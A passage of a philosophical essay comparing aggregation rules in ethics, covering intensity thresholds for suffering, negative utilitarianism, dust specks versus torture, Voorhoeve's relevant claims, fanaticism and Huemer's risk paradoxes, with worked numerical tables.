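A defender might instead deny that the threshold is sharp. Justin Klocksiem defends a sharp step between bearable and unbearable suffering, but Vinding thinks people can find suffering unbearable to a greater or lesser degree. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. In the same way, a single case of completely unbearable suffering could be worse than any number of completely bearable ones, even if no exact line separates bearable from unbearable suffering.

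Vagueness explains why nobody can point to the step that fails, but not how a rule could avoid having one. The theorem holds even if nobody knows where the break is, and every way of making a vague line precise puts a break somewhere. Vagueness about baldness is harmless because little depends on whether a borderline case counts as bald. With a lexical threshold, however, the ranking of one person's suffering against a billion people's can depend on a borderline case.

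A threshold may also be sharp but in an unknown place. Bergman suggests that in practice we should assign probabilities to where it lies. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 6, and that someone first tries to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering. Suffering at 5 has a 50% chance of being extreme, and suffering at 4.1 has a 5% chance. One person at 5 then contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the expected total and one at 4.1 contributes 0.05 × 4.1 = 0.205, so 13 people at 4.1 are worse than one at 5. Between 4 and 6, enough people with milder suffering can therefore outweigh one person with worse suffering.

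But the break has only moved down to 4. A person at 4.001 has a small chance of suffering extremely and so takes priority over any number of people at 4, who have no chance of it. If the threshold could lie anywhere down to zero, the faintest discomfort takes priority over any amount of happiness. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore brings the rule closer to lexical negative utilitarianism, unless we ignore very small probabilities.

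### Outcomes we cannot compare

The theorem assumes completeness, which a defender of thresholds could reject by saying that one severe harm is incomparable with some numbers of milder harms. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a weaker result for this case, using a third relation that Knutsson restates for harms. One harm minimally outranks another if, for some number of cases of the first, no number of cases of the second is worse. If the first harm in a chain minimally outranks the last, some harm in the chain minimally outranks the next one.

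So a defender no longer has to say that one person at 5 is worse than a trillion people at 4.9. But she still has to accept that, for some pair of neighbouring pains, no number of cases of the lesser pain is worse than a certain fixed number of cases of the greater one. That is easier to accept than a strong break, but it is still surprising for two pains that feel almost the same. The ranking also gives no guidance to someone who can prevent only one of two incomparable outcomes.

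### Degrees of truth

Knutsson examines whether sequence arguments work in many-valued logic, where a statement can be partly true, with a degree of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). As a pain gets slightly milder, a claim about how bad it is can become slightly less true instead of switching suddenly from true to false.

In this logic, transitivity has several versions, and the choice between them makes a large difference over a long chain. Suppose that at each of the 99 steps from torture to a mild ache, it is true to degree 0.99 (almost completely true) that the larger group with the milder pain is at least as badly off, taken together, as the smaller group before it. The table applies three versions that Knutsson considers, along with his assumption that the degrees of truth of "A is worse than B" and "B is at least as bad as A" add up to 1.

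| How truth carries over from two steps to their conclusion | Least truth of "the aches are at least as bad as the torture" | Most truth of "the torture is worse" |
|---|---|---|
| At least as true as the less true step | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| At least as true as the product of the two | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| At least the sum of the two, minus 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the last version, every step can be almost completely true while it is also almost completely true that the torture is worse. Knutsson proves that this version generally doesn't make the sequence argument valid. With either of the other versions, if it is completely true that the first harm weakly outranks the last, then it is also completely true, for some neighbouring pair, that the earlier harm weakly outranks the later one.

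A defender can also weaken her claim. Knutsson constructs a case with three harms in which it is true to degree 0.7 that the first outranks the third, but true only to degree 0.5 that each outranks the next. He finds most of the strong versions of transitivity intuitively doubtful. But a restricted form of the product version may be acceptable, so he thinks there is still some room, though not much, for a convincing sequence argument.

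These results describe a kind of gradual priority that ordinary logic doesn't allow. But Knutsson leaves open what it means for "this outcome is worse than that one" to be 0.7 true, and a person who has to choose needs to know what to do with such a number. If she goes by whichever ranking is more true, and the values are those in the last row of the table, she would exchange the huge number of aches for a smaller number of slightly worse pains. She would make similar exchanges up the chain until one person is tortured, but she would then prefer the original aches to the torture.

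### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and Rachels accept that "worse than" can be circular in this way. They can agree that each step down the chain makes things worse and also that the torture is worse than any number of aches. By giving up transitivity, they can keep every judgment about a pair of outcomes without an abrupt jump between any two similar pains.

Suppose someone acts on all these judgments. She starts with the 10 to the power 297 aches and pays a little to replace them with a thousandth as many pains at 0.2, which she considers an improvement. After 99 such trades, one person suffers torture. She considers this worse than the aches, so she pays to return to them, and the trades can begin again. An intensity threshold can avoid this kind of money pump.

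Giving up transitivity also means giving up the kind of rule discussed here, because any formula that assigns each outcome a number, or a pair of numbers compared in lexical order, ranks outcomes transitively. If the ranking of the outcomes in the chain is circular, then whichever one a person chooses, another is better.

### Rules with no break between pains

The plain sum has no break because it gives each pain a finite badness and adds them up. Weak negative utilitarianism and finite weights that rise with intensity have no break for the same reason. Exponential prioritarianism, whose weight changes smoothly with each person's welfare, has none either. All of these views imply that enough mild aches are worse than torture. Tranquilism has no break if we only add up cravings, but it has one if we also set an intensity threshold.

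Capping the value of happiness while letting suffering add up without limit doesn't create a jump between milder and worse pains, but it means that enough headaches can outweigh any amount of happiness. Lexical negative utilitarianism also has no jump between pains. It puts the jump between no pain and any pain, so even the faintest ache outweighs any amount of happiness. Leximin has a jump wherever one person is even slightly worse off than another.

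If all pains lie on a single scale, which still needs a separate argument, a finite weight can work almost like a threshold. Suppose a pain's badness is its intensity raised to the power 15. Two people at 9.9 are still worse than one at 10, so similar pains remain easy to trade. But it takes 10 to the power 30 mild aches to equal one torture, a hundred times the number of future people in the estimate Mogensen cites, so in practice no number of aches would outweigh the torture. The drawback is that it also takes nearly 33,000 people at 5, in the middle of the scale, to equal one person at 10.

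## Can many small harms outweigh a large gain or a single extreme harm?

In Case A, a million people lose 0.001 each so that others gain 2,000 units. In Case C, either one person loses 10,000 through torture or a hundred million people lose 1 each through a headache. Many people would probably accept the trade in Case A, at least when 2,000 people share the gain, and would prevent the torture rather than the headaches in Case C.

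The table treats each loss as a brief stretch of suffering, except under prioritarianism and leximin, which look at whole lives.

| Rule | Case A | Worse outcome in Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2,000 − 1,000 = +1,000, accepts | Headaches, 100 million to 10,000 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, k = 3 | 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000, refuses | Headaches, 300 million to 30,000 |
| Suffering to the power 1.5 | 2,000 − 32 = +1,968, accepts | Headaches, 100 million to 1 million |
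| Exponential prioritarianism, a = 0.1 | One winner: 0.37 − 36.8 = −36.4, refuses. 2,000 winners: 70.0 − 36.8 = +33.2, accepts | Torture, about 10^434 to 3.9 million |
| Leximin | The worst off fall from 10 to 9.999, refuses | Torture, because the victim ends lowest |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | −1,000, refuses | Headaches, 100 million to 10,000 |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | (−1,000, +2,000), refuses | Headaches, 100 million to 10,000 |
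| Tranquilism, adding up cravings | −1,000, refuses; but +1,000, accepts, if the gains relieve cravings | Headaches, 100 million to 10,000 |
| Intensity threshold at 5,000 | (0, +1,000), accepts | Torture, (−10,000, 0) to (0, −100 million) |
| Ceiling of 1 million on happiness | 0.09 − 1,000, refuses | Headaches, 100 million to 10,000 |

Under weak negative utilitarianism, Case A is a net loss at any weight above 2, but only if the losses count as suffering. If value is assigned to whole lives instead, the people who drop to 9.999 have only lost a little happiness, so Case A is a net gain of 1,000. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, the two outcomes are then equally good. It also matters whether anyone would notice a loss of 0.001, a thousandth of a headache. Tranquilists count only cravings that people feel, so on their view an unnoticed loss isn't bad.

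In Case C, a constant weight changes nothing, because it multiplies the torture and the headaches alike. A weight that rises with intensity can change the result only if it rises steeply. With a power of 1.5, the headaches are still a hundred times worse than the torture, and with a power of 2 they tie. In Case A, the power of 1.5 also makes suffering below intensity 1 count for less than an equal amount of happiness, so the million losses come to only about 32. Anyone who wants suffering to count for more than happiness would need a different formula for very mild pains.

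The exponential rule gives the popular verdicts when 2,000 people share the gain, but not when one person gets all of it. With a = 0.1, no gain to a single person at 10, however large, outweighs a loss of 0.001 to each of 10,000 other people, although their losses total only 10 units. In Case C, the rule ranks the torture as worse for any a above about 0.0012. A large enough number of headaches would still be worse than the torture, but with a = 0.1 that number has 436 digits.

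An intensity threshold gives the popular verdicts in both versions. Neither outcome in Case A contains extreme suffering, so the rule uses the plain sum. (A total threshold does the same only while the world's total suffering is below the threshold.) But someone whose suffering is just below the threshold gets no more protection than under the plain sum. With the threshold at 5,000, the rule would allow one person to suffer 4,999 units so that 5,000 others could gain 1 each.

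### A pinprick against a world of bliss

Absolute negative utilitarianism rules out Case A because it gives the gain no weight. It would also rule out a century of bliss for everyone else if the only loss were one person's pinprick. Critics call this the pinprick objection, and many think it alone refutes the view. Knutsson distinguishes it from the objection that a negative utilitarian would have to kill everyone, since people could give up the bliss peacefully.

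Using happiness only to break ties doesn't help, because the pinprick makes the amounts of suffering unequal. Tranquilism has the same problem if everyone was already content. A finite weight avoids it. If a pinprick is 0.01 units of suffering and suffering has a weight of k = 3, then 0.03 units of happiness make up for it.

Defenders of the absolute view can point out that happiness is very useful in practice because it keeps away boredom, loneliness and despair. The objection excludes these effects, and people may find that hard to imagine. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, by Vinding, adds a comparison that he credits to Anthony DiGiovanni. A classical utilitarian values knowledge, friendship and freedom only for their effects on pleasure and pain, so without those effects she would give up any amount of all three for one tiny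 pleasure. She would reply that the example excludes everything that normally makes them matter, and the negative utilitarian can say the same about bliss.

The comparison shows that any theory with a single basic value has consequences like this. But the two cases may not be equally hard to accept. It is strange to value friendship that has no effect on experience, whereas bliss is an experience and seems good to the people who have it.

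### Gustafsson's century of bliss

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson grants that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), he offers a case that he thinks has no counterpart. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain.

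If enough people exist, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture. If a pinprick causes 0.01 units of suffering and an hour of torture causes 10,000, a century of torture causes about 8.8 billion units. The pinpricks cause more than that once there are about 880 billion people. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, the outcome with the torture is then better.

A defender can answer the ordinary pinprick objection, which weighs bliss against suffering, by saying that suffering matters more. That answer doesn't work here, because the outcome with the bliss also contains less torture. It is also more equal, and according to Gustafsson it is overwhelmingly in everyone's interest.

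Vinding replies that the case doesn't affect views with a threshold. Someone who thinks a century of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks will choose the bliss. He is right, as the table shows. The case is an objection only to rules under which enough pinpricks outweigh the torture and bliss has no value, or only enough to break ties. Without the bliss, one century of torture would also be better than enough pinpricks under the plain sum. Vinding says classical utilitarians reach the right answer in Gustafsson's case only by accident.

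He also constructs counterexamples to classical utilitarianism. In one, everyone in the first outcome has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the second outcome, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and then two more tiny pleasures. The plain sum is higher in the second outcome if enough people exist, because each person who isn't tortured ends up ahead by two tiny pleasures instead of behind by one tiny pain.

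Gustafsson answers that if the pleasures match the pains, most people are better off in the second outcome. Vinding thinks this assumes that pleasure can make up for pain, which is what they disagree about. But the cases differ in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions, because everyone in Gustafsson's case, including the torture victim, is better off with the bliss when measured in units of wellbeing. The plain sum never ranks an outcome lower when it is better for everyone in those units. Vinding therefore has to dispute the units, as he did in answer to Ord's example of a trade that everyone wants. He notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would consider a century without any pain better than bliss and a pinprick.

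Another of his cases gives everyone except the victim 50 years of torture and 50 years of correspondingly intense pleasure, plus one tiny pleasure. Under the plain sum, this is better than a neutral century for everybody if the population is large enough. The units seem much more doubtful here. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they wouldn't endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

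Gustafsson gives a separate argument against thresholds, which compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. An intensity threshold implies that the second outcome is better. Vinding replies that nearly every theory has a jump somewhere, since a classical utilitarian also thinks that one barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral states. But neutral states never add up because they contribute nothing, whereas a century of almost severe pain is very bad for everyone who has it.

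He also says that the case doesn't apply to views with several smaller breaks. But if the priority in such a view applies only once there are three severe pains, Gustafsson could change the case so that three of the billions of people in bliss each have one.

### One great good against any number of small harms

The rules so far either add small harms to everything else or don't let them add up to an extreme harm. Under lexical total utilitarianism, small harms also can't outweigh a great good. Erik Carlson proposed a version in 2007. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) uses the view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because it implies that no number of lives barely worth living contains as much wellbeing as a population of excellent ones.

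As Mogensen explains it, each person's welfare is a pair (a, b). Roughly, a measures how well the life goes in truly important matters, such as autonomy or meaning, and b measures how well it goes in more trivial ones. A life barely not worth living has a = 0 and a negative b. As with Bergman's two-number rule, we add the a values and the b values separately and, in the simplest version, compare the totals lexically.

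One deeply good life at (1, 0) and a quadrillion lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1 quadrillion), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). The same is true for any number of lives at (0, −1). In Case C, if torture lowers a and headaches lower only b, the torture is worse than any number of headaches. But enough deeply good lives can still compensate for torture under this rule. For example, eleven deeply good lives at a = 1 outweigh one tortured life at a = −10.

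The simplest version gives priority to even the slightest difference in a. Life (0.0001, −1,000) ranks above life (0, 1,000), although it is only minutely more meaningful and far less pleasant. Nebel therefore argues that an advantage in what matters most should have priority only if it is large enough. On his rule, (a, b) is at least as good as (c, d) if and only if one of these conditions holds:

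- a − c > Δ
- a ≥ c, and either b ≥ d or (a − c) ÷ (d − b) > Δ ÷ δ

Here Δ is the minimum difference in important things, and δ is a positive amount of trivial things. Suppose Δ = 1 and δ = 10. An advantage of 0.5 in important things can make up for a shortfall of less than 5 in trivial things, and an advantage greater than 1 makes up for any shortfall. If one outcome is ahead by 0.5 in important things and behind by 100 in trivial things, neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the rule's ranking is incomplete.

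The minimum removes the priority of tiny advantages but creates a sudden jump at Δ. An advantage of exactly 1 makes up for less than 10 units of trivial losses, while an advantage of 1.01 makes up for any number. The minimum applies to the total across people, so small advantages can add up to reach it. If 2,000 people each gain 0.001 in what matters most, the total gain is 2, and no number of trivial losses to others can outweigh it.

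Within one life, it often seems reasonable to accept unlimited small harms for one great good. A scientist might put up with any number of mosquito bites to make an important discovery. This is harder to accept across lives, because a quadrillion people whose lives are slightly bad would get no share of the good. Each would have been a little better off never existing, and the only thing to weigh against this is the great meaning of someone else's life.

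Refusing also has a drawback, because anyone who accepts Mogensen's torture premise must then hold that some tortured lives cannot be compensated for. Lexical total utilitarianism avoids this conclusion by holding that no number of trivial harms can be worse than a tortured life or outweigh a deeply good one. This position is consistent, but its most surprising consequence is that people with barely bad lives count for almost nothing against a single excellent life.

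### The case for adding headaches

Norcross argues that consequentialists should let small harms add up without limit. His claim in *Comparing Harms* (1997) is that relieving enough headaches would outweigh the loss of an innocent person's life. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, objects that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that his supporting analogy is dubious. A second argument, which Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, presents as a consequence of ordinary moral intuitions, has only two steps:

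- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that all of them have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

One death seems better than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since five of them would be expected to die. It also seems plausible that those risks are better than five million day-long headaches when we think about one person at a time. Someone with a bad headache might drive to a pharmacy for painkillers and accept a small chance of a fatal crash. If both comparisons are right and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

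The second step is more doubtful when we consider everyone together. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is over 99%. Someone who thinks that a death is worse than any number of headaches can say that the gamble is good for each person beforehand but almost certain to end badly. The same conflict between people's prospects and the final outcome divides ex ante from ex post prioritarians. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) suggests a psychological explanation. The stories that make the two steps plausible involve the same small risk, but people tend to treat it as zero in one and give it too much weight in the other. If so, the intuitions behind the two steps may not be about the same thing.

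### Dust specks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of Case C compares one person being tortured for 50 years with an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. He argued that the torture is the better outcome. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends the same answer and started a long exchange with readers.

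One argument that many small harms can outweigh an extreme one uses a sequence that changes both duration and intensity. It starts with ten minutes of severe pain for one person. The next step is pain of the same intensity that lasts one second less but affects 100,000 times as many people. This repeats until each pain lasts one second. Each one-second pain is then replaced with ten minutes of very slightly milder pain, and the process starts again. Anyone who denies that every step makes things worse has to say either that a one-second difference can matter more than any number of people, or that a barely noticeable difference in intensity can outweigh both longer duration and any number of people. A threshold based on intensity alone would break the sequence at a step where intensity drops.

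A simpler argument in the post is that infinitely many mild pains are infinitely bad, while one torture is only finitely bad. This assumes that both are on the same scale. With the pair (E, R), infinitely many mild pains make R infinitely bad but do not change E, so the torture is still worse even though its badness is finite.

The post also appeals to scope neglect, people's tendency to respond to large numbers as if they were much smaller. For example, people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Scope neglect is a good reason to distrust the feeling that no number of specks could be worse than torture. It less clearly supports adding the specks, because we must also judge enormous populations at every step of the sequence, and our sense that each step makes things worse may be no more reliable.

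Ibrahim Dagher, one of the readers, prefers what he calls bounded aggregation, which limits how bad the specks can be in total. The blogger's follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, objects that if the limit applies to every kind of pain, torture on Earth would hardly matter once enough people elsewhere were being tortured too. Dagher could limit only the total badness of mild pains, but that would still violate separability.

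Another reader put the threshold at the point where pain becomes unbearable. According to the follow-up post, however, whether someone can bear a pain may depend on trivial things such as the colour of the light in the room. If changing the lamp made one person's pain unbearable, this threshold would imply that the change was worse than torturing any number of people whose pain stayed just below it. A defender could set the threshold by how the pain feels instead of by what causes it, but the light might also affect how it feels.

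Some readers doubted that a speck of dust is bad at all. One said he sometimes lightly scratches his palm when he is bored and is no less happy for it. If a speck does no harm at all, no number of specks matters, and even a classical utilitarian would prevent the torture. Case C avoids this confusion by using headaches that each count as a harm of 1.

One reply was that almost anyone would accept a speck of dust to spare a stranger from torture. If everyone with a speck would make that choice, it seems odd to choose the torture for their sake. The post's author answers that people who understood how bad the specks are in total would prefer the torture. But each person with a speck is comparing one speck with one torture, and may not think that other people's specks strengthen her own complaint.

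### Claims too weak to count

Alex Voorhoeve turns this idea into a principle of choice he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) starts from two common judgments: we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but we ought to save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. The principle explains both by adding up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim.

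In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes that we count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who wants to avoid paralysis even if it means that a stranger dies, but it is much harder to sympathise with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

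Suppose that the strength of a claim is the amount at stake, and that a claim counts if it is at least 1% as strong as the strongest opposing one. In Case C, a headache is only 0.01% as bad as the torture, so it doesn't count and we prevent the torture. Case B trades one person's torture for gains of 1 each for a million others, and we refuse because each gain is also too small to count. In Case A, a loss of 0.001 is too small to count against a gain of 2,000 or 1, so we accept both versions. Many people would like these verdicts.

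But the principle can't serve as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose we can prevent only one of three things:

- one person losing 10,000
- 200 people losing 100 each
- 100,000 people losing 1 each.

In the choice between the one person and the 200, the smaller losses count because each is 1% of the larger one. They total 20,000, which exceeds the one person's loss of 10,000, so we help the 200. In the choice between the 200 and the 100,000, the losses of 1 also count, and their total of 100,000 exceeds 20,000, so we help the 100,000. But in the choice between the one person and the 100,000, the losses of 1 are too small to count, so we help the one person, which makes the three choices circular.

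If all three options are available, we could compare every claim with the loss of 10,000. The losses of 1 are then too small to count, and we help the 200 people. Without the first option, we would help the 100,000 people instead. Someone who asks only what we owe to the people affected by a choice can perhaps accept that the right choice depends on which other options exist, but a ranking of outcomes should not change in this way.

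A second difficulty is that small losses can pile up on the same people. Suppose a million people would each lose 0.001 so that one other person could gain 1. The million people's claims don't count, so we accept the trade. After 10,000 such trades, the million people have each fallen from 10 to 0, and 10,000 others have gained 1 each. If we had faced all this as a single decision, we would have refused, because the losses of 10 would have been the strongest claims. A defender would have to judge long-term policies as a whole.

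A transitive rule can give the same verdicts in Cases A, B and C. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proposes a formula that combines average welfare with the total shortfall of everyone below a threshold:

V = λ × (the sum of w − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare)

where w is one person's welfare, θ is the threshold and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 for a population of a given size.

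With θ at zero and λ at ½, the torture in Case C takes the victim 9,990 units below zero, which lowers V by about 4,995. The headaches lower the average by at most 1, so they lower V by at most 0.5, however many people have them. The rule also prohibits Case B, because a million people gaining 1 each adds only about 0.5 to V. It permits Case A, because nobody falls below zero and the average rises.

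It does this by making the extra weight grow with the population. Among a million people, a unit of welfare below zero counts for about a million times as much as a unit above it, so the compensation rate depends on how many people exist, including people whom the choice doesn't affect. The extra weight also depends little on how severe the suffering is. If one person falls from 0 to −1, the loss outweighs a gain of 0.99 for everyone else, although her life has become only slightly bad. And if the hundred million people with headaches were already below zero, the rule would rank their headaches as worse than the torture.

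## What does each rule say about a tiny chance of extreme suffering?

Norcross's argument about headaches relied on the risk of a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy, which most people take without much thought. In Case D, the bad outcome is worse and less likely. Someone faces a one-in-a-billion chance of torture, a loss of 10,000 units, in return for a guaranteed gain of 1 unit.

The table ranks gambles by expected value. It includes both versions of prioritarianism, ex ante (based on people's prospects) and ex post (based on the results). The last column shows the largest chance of torture that each rule allows for a gain of 1. The figures for the ceiling on happiness are based on an assumed population of about a million.

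| Rule | Case D | Largest chance accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 − 0.00001 = +0.99999, accepts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, k = 3 | 1 − 0.00003 = +0.99997, accepts | 1 in 30,000 |
| Suffering to the power 1.5 | 1 − 0.001 = +0.999, accepts | 1 in a million |
| Exponential prioritarianism, a = 0.1, ex ante | Expected welfare rises from 10 to 10.99999, accepts | 1 in 10,000 |
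| Exponential prioritarianism, a = 0.1, ex post | 0.035 − about 10^425, refuses | About 1 in 10^435 |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | −0.00001, refuses | None |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | (−0.00001, +1), refuses | None |
| Tranquilism, adding up cravings | −0.00001, refuses; but +0.99999, accepts, if the gain relieves a craving | None; 1 in 10,000 if the gain relieves a craving |
| Intensity threshold at 5,000 | (−0.00001, +1), refuses | None |
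| Ceiling of 1 million on happiness | 0.000045 − 0.00001, accepts | About 1 in 220 million |

A constant weight changes the critical odds only by the factor k. It leads to refusing Case D only if k exceeds 100,000, and a single headache would then need more than 100,000 units of happiness to make up for it. A weight that rises with intensity can lead to refusal without counting headaches so heavily. If badness is intensity raised to a power, any power above 2.25 is enough.

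The two versions of prioritarianism give opposite results. The ex post version rejects the gamble because the torture lowers the score by about 10 to the power 434, and one-billionth of that is still vast. It rejects the gamble for any *a* above about 0.0014. The ex ante version accepts the gamble because the person's prospects improve.

An intensity threshold rules out the gamble however small the chance of torture, because any such chance makes the expected E negative. But the rule favours driving over staying at home if staying in carries even a slightly greater chance of burning to death. The friend's headache doesn't affect the decision in either case.

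### Fanaticism

Fanaticism means letting an arbitrarily small probability of an extreme outcome override a certain moderate one. As *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states it, for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same property recklessness, and note that Hayden Wilkinson calls it fanaticism. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with a probability of 0.999 instead, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one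 chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

The story also works with suffering. Ten years of suffering with a probability of 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, and a hundred years with a probability of 0.999² seems worse still. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, the final gamble, a negligible chance of a huge amount of suffering, is worse than a certain year of suffering. So she should choose the certain year.

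Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. For suffering, these are:

- Recklessness: for any certain amount of suffering, and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger amount is worse.
- Timidity: at some point, a tiny drop in the probability of suffering matters so much that no increase in the amount can outweigh it.
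- Non-transitivity: "worse than" isn't always transitive.

The proof uses the devil's sequence. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the amount of suffering always outweighs a small enough drop in its probability. A finite number of these drops can make the probability as low as we like. By transitivity, the final gamble is worse than the certain suffering at the start, so the theory is reckless.

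A defender of thresholds has fewer replies to this sequence than to the one from torture to a mild ache. There might be a gap between two kinds of pain, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has a well-established numerical scale with no natural boundary between high and low. Francis's summary of their paper gives an everyday example of each fault. It would be too timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and too reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win.

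### Rising stakes and fixed stakes

Under expected value, a rule is reckless about suffering exactly when it sets no limit on how bad suffering can be. The plain sum, weak negative utilitarianism and ex post exponential prioritarianism are therefore all reckless. But under these rules, a small chance of suffering can outweigh a certain gain only if enough suffering is at stake. On the plain sum, if the chance is one in 10 to the power 21, it takes more than 10 to the power 17 tortures to outweigh a certain gain of 1, which is far more victims than all the people who have ever lived.

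A threshold rule becomes fanatical with one fixed outcome. It lets the risk of a single torture outweigh any amount of everyday goods, whether the probability is one in a billion or one in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories treat infinite payoffs similarly, preferring any chance of one to any guaranteed finite payoff. Under a threshold rule, the torture needs only ordinary, finite badness to have this effect.

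*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes how maximizing expected value can require people to give up enormous present benefits for a chance of an astronomically large benefit in the distant future, even if that chance is only 10⁻³⁰. A classical utilitarian mostly faces fanaticism when she thinks about vast populations, but someone with an intensity threshold faces it whenever she does something that carries a tiny risk of extreme suffering, such as driving a car or lighting a stove.

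### Huemer's three options

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical priority breaks down once people are unsure what their actions will do. He has in mind absolute duties as well as views about value, but his argument carries over to torture. A defender of lexical priority has three natural ways to treat an action that might lead to torture:

- Zero tolerance: avoid the action if the probability of torture is above zero, whatever the benefits.
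- Maximal tolerance: avoid it whatever the benefits only if torture is certain, and otherwise allow it if the benefits are large enough.
- A cut-off: avoid it whatever the benefits if the probability is above some level, such as 1%, and allow it below that level if the benefits are large enough.

Huemer argues that zero tolerance makes absurd demands. His example is Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece if we paid for their training, though the chance is usually minute. If any chance of a masterpiece outweighs any quantity of lesser goods, then all charitable money should go to art schools, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

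Under maximal tolerance, the priority given to preventing torture would almost never affect a decision, because hardly anything is completely certain. This rule would allow an action with a 99.9% chance of torture if enough people gained from it, even though torture is supposed to be beyond compensation.

The cut-off leads to a paradox. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and two acts would each bring a million people 1 unit and carry a 0.6% chance of torture. Each act's risk is below the cut-off, so each is allowed. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one torture from doing both is 1 − 0.994² = 0.011964, or about 1.2%. This is above the cut-off, so no benefit could justify doing both.

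This violates a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The principle doesn't apply to a bomb disposal expert who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because it isn't appropriate to cut one wire if she has already cut the other. In the torture case, neither act changes the effects of the other.

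The paradox also arises for good deeds. Suppose two projects each have a 0.6% chance of preventing a torture, and the same money could cure many headaches. If we judge the projects separately, each falls below the cut-off, so we should cure the headaches instead. But together they have about a 1.2% chance of preventing at least one torture, which is above it, so we should fund both.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made a related argument against absolute moral prohibitions in 2006. In their example, as Huemer reports it, a skier poses a mortal threat to several people, and nobody can be sure whether he means to. They assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if the threat is unintentional. If there are two such skiers, a probability cut-off can permit killing either one but forbid killing both, because the chance that at least one of them meant no harm is higher than the chance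 for either alone.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, replies that this kind of argument succeeds only against theories that prohibit an action whatever the alternatives are. Suppose a doctor's theory forbids a dangerous drug in all circumstances. If the only alternative is a drug that is certain to kill the patient, the theory still forbids the one that might save him. A theory that compares the available options avoids this problem. The threshold rules discussed here rank outcomes against each other, so they always leave at least one option that is no worse than the rest.

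Ranking gambles by their expected E and R also avoids the paradox of combined risks. Two acts that each carry a 0.6% chance of torture lower expected E by 60 separately and by 120 together, so the rule forbids them either way. But this is a zero-tolerance rule, so Huemer's objection that such rules make absurd demands still applies.

### Ways to keep the cut-off

Someone could apply the cut-off to the two acts together, which would make the second act wrong once the agent had performed the first. Huemer replies that this would rule out ordinary policies. Suppose a court with a 1% cut-off convicts people only if the chance that they are innocent is below one in 100,000. Over a million convictions close to that limit, it will almost certainly punish an innocent person, so the policy as a whole would be forbidden.

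It is also unclear whose actions belong to the sequence. If other people's actions count, a jury has to demand more and more evidence as other juries convict more defendants. If only a person's own actions count, two members of the same jury may need different amounts of evidence because one has served before.

Another option is to apply the cut-off to each potential victim separately, so that no one person may face more than, say, a 10% risk. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways and save many times more lives than he takes:

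- He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent.
- He can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Shooting the man is the only option that exposes anyone to a risk above 10%, so the rule forbids it but allows the soldier to destroy a city. Under such a rule, a million certain deaths can rank as better than a small chance of one death if the danger is spread over enough people.

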